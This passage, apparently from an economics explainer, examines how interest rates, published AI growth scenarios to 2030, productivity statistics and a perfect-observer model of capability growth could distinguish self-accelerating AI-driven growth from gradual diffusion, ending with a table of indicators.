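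Investors are rarely certain, though, and doubt weakens the signal. Take a ten-year bond and suppose that consumption will either grow by 2% a year throughout or speed up halfway and average 6%. If investors give the faster path a probability $p$, the bond's yearly rate solves

$$e^{-10r}=e^{-10\rho}\left[(1-p)e^{-0.2\theta}+p\,e^{-0.6\theta}\right].$$

With the same values of $\rho$ and $\theta$ as before, this gives the following rates.

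| Probability of the faster path (invented example) | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

A 10% chance of an enormous change would raise interest rates by about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily cause or hide a rise of that size. The AI building boom can also raise rates by itself, because companies are competing to borrow for data centres, and gradual diffusion would have the same effect.

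The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the gains. If most of the new income went to a few shareholders, everyone else might save more for fear of losing their jobs, which would push interest rates down. Investors can also be wrong. An investor who is sure the market has missed a coming growth explosion can bet on higher rates, but may have to wait years for the payoff, and the winnings would be worth little if AI made everyone rich or killed everyone.

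These objections mean a small rise is poor evidence for a singularity and a flat rate is only moderate evidence against one. A jump of several points, with no inflation scare or budget crisis to explain it, would be much harder to reconcile with gradual diffusion. No such jump had occurred by July.

### How different 2030 could look

Self-accelerating growth is easy to tell apart from gradual diffusion if the change is large enough. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how large it might be, using a model that projects growth, wages and jobs up to 2030 from assumptions about AI's progress. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper, and the researchers say the views are their own.

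In the modest scenario, AI still adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in 2030 and raises unemployment by only 0.1 points. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

An economy that grew by 2.5% a year would take 28 years to double, and one that kept growing by 15% would take five. A fall in labour's share from 60% to 45% in four years would be 3.75 points a year, about eight times as fast as the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus measured after 2000. The speed of the fall could separate the two kinds of growth, although its direction can't. Workers as a group would still earn more if GDP grew by over a third in the period, since $60/45\approx1.33$, but that would do little for those without a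 job.

In the scenario between these two, which Korinek and colleagues call substantial, GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4%. The 8% is presumably the gain from AI alone, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would add about that much in four years. The median answers in the team's survey of American adults were consistent with this scenario. Its effects would be large by historical standards but might not be visible in a single year's figures.

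None of the scenarios is a forecast, and even the extreme one would not settle whether a singularity had begun. Its 15% growth is below Nordhaus's 20% threshold and, more importantly, the rate could stop rising once AI has taken over the work it can do. Only a growth rate that kept rising after 2030 would fit the definition.

### Why early detection is hard

Gradual diffusion can make growth accelerate for years. Suppose a technology will eventually raise productivity by 10%, and its use rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to 90% of the economy over 20 years. At the start, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Ten years later, when adoption is fastest, it adds about 0.55, and after that its contribution shrinks. The first decade looks like the beginning of self-accelerating growth, and the difference shows only when adoption passes the halfway point.

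Steady exponential growth is also easy to mistake for acceleration, because it bends upwards on an ordinary chart even though its percentage growth never changes. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line and only accelerating growth bends upwards, but the bend can be very slight. For example, if two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2.3% every year while the other grows by 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.4% and 2.6%, they are the same size again after four years and never differ by more than about 0.4% along the way. If the second economy's growth rate keeps rising by 0.2 points a year, it is still only about 6% larger than the first after ten years.

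Real data add noise. Suppose that quarterly productivity growth, expressed as an annual rate, typically varies by 2.5 percentage points around its average. For a lasting improvement of half a point to stand out at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about

$$\left(\frac{1.645\times2.5}{0.5}\right)^2\approx68$$

quarters, or 17 years. A jump to the growth of the extreme scenario would be visible in the first quarter. Economic statistics are therefore good at confirming an explosion and bad at warning of one.

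Revisions make the problem worse. The first estimate of a quarter's productivity growth can be wrong by a full percentage point, as it was for the end of 2025, and an error that large can create or erase an apparent acceleration. The tracker's one-year averages smooth out some of the noise, but they take a year to fully reflect a new growth rate.

### The limits of a perfect observer

In October 2026, Li and colleagues calculated how long someone with perfect data would need to tell accelerating growth from steady growth in AI capability, rather than in the economy. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate under steady growth, while under acceleration each one makes the next arrive sooner on average.

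The setup makes the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it took effect, what the starting rate was, and how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. Any acceleration begins with the first improvement. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, whether growth is accelerating, and may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction.

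If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount $\ell$, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

$$n\approx3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}.$$

The evidence in each waiting time grows with the square of how far the rate has drifted. Over $n$ improvements, the total is proportional to $\ell^2n^3$, where $\ell$ is the acceleration per improvement. The observer can decide once this total is large enough, so if $\ell$ is half as large, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements.

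To convert this to months, Li and colleagues start with a doubling time of about 4.5 months and use the exponents they had borrowed for illustration, which give $\lambda-\beta=0.39$. The last column shows the average time left before the model's explosion, when capability becomes infinite.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
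| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

A perfect observer can recognise the acceleration with more than half of the expected time remaining if progress comes in many small steps, but only almost at the end if it comes in a few large jumps. When progress comes in doublings, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The doubling time in this example starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would fall short of 95%.

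Li and colleagues say that these numbers are not forecasts, and nobody knows the right size for an "improvement". Most of the observer's advantages would also be missing in practice. If the starting rate were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Their analysis also doesn't cover an acceleration that begins partway through, the case people worry about most.

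An outsider who sees only published models and papers can't overcome this limit with better analysis. Other information could help, such as how much computing power a laboratory used for each gain and how much of the work people did. Companies have that information long before the gains affect GDP.

### Which indicators to watch

The most useful indicators follow from the mechanism of a singularity. Inside laboratories, progress would keep speeding up without a matching rise in chips or staff. Across the economy, producing more machines would take less and less human labour. Spending on computers, software and electricity would rise under both self-accelerating growth and gradual diffusion, so a rise alone does not distinguish them.

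The table compares the two kinds of growth. The readings are from the Stanford tracker in July 2026, except where the table gives another source. "No" in the last column marks an indicator that can't separate the two.

| Indicator | Gradual diffusion predicts | Self-accelerating growth predicts | Latest reading | How early it would move | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, after allowing for chips and staff | At most a lasting step up | A continuing rise | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 (METR, November) | First, inside laboratories | Yes, if the rise continues and outsiders can check it |
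| Elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital | Any value | Above 1 | Close to 1 for capital as a whole (Nordhaus, 2017) | Before growth takes off | No, estimates are too imprecise |
| Ten-year real interest rate | A small rise from investment | A rise of several points, if investors expect it | Mild | Possibly years ahead | No, unless the rise is very large |
| Information equipment and software in the capital stock | A rise | A rise towards 100% | Two mild, one strong on an old trend | Early, during construction | No |
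| Electricity generation | Faster growth where companies build data centres | Faster growth that continues | Mild | Early, during construction | No |
| Primary energy consumption | Little change | Faster growth, unless efficiency keeps up | Neutral | After electricity | No |
| Capital's share of income | Stable, or a slow rise | A rise of several points a year | Strong, on an old trend | Before the fastest growth | By its speed, not its direction |
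| Capital's share along the supply chain | Well below 100% | A rise towards 100% | Both series neutral | As machines take over production | Yes |
| Labour productivity and TFP growth | A rise for some years, then a fall | A continuing rise | Both neutral | Late | Only once adoption has slowed |
| Output growth | A modest, temporary rise | A rise beyond 15 or 20% a year | Neutral | Last | Yes, but too late to serve as a warning |
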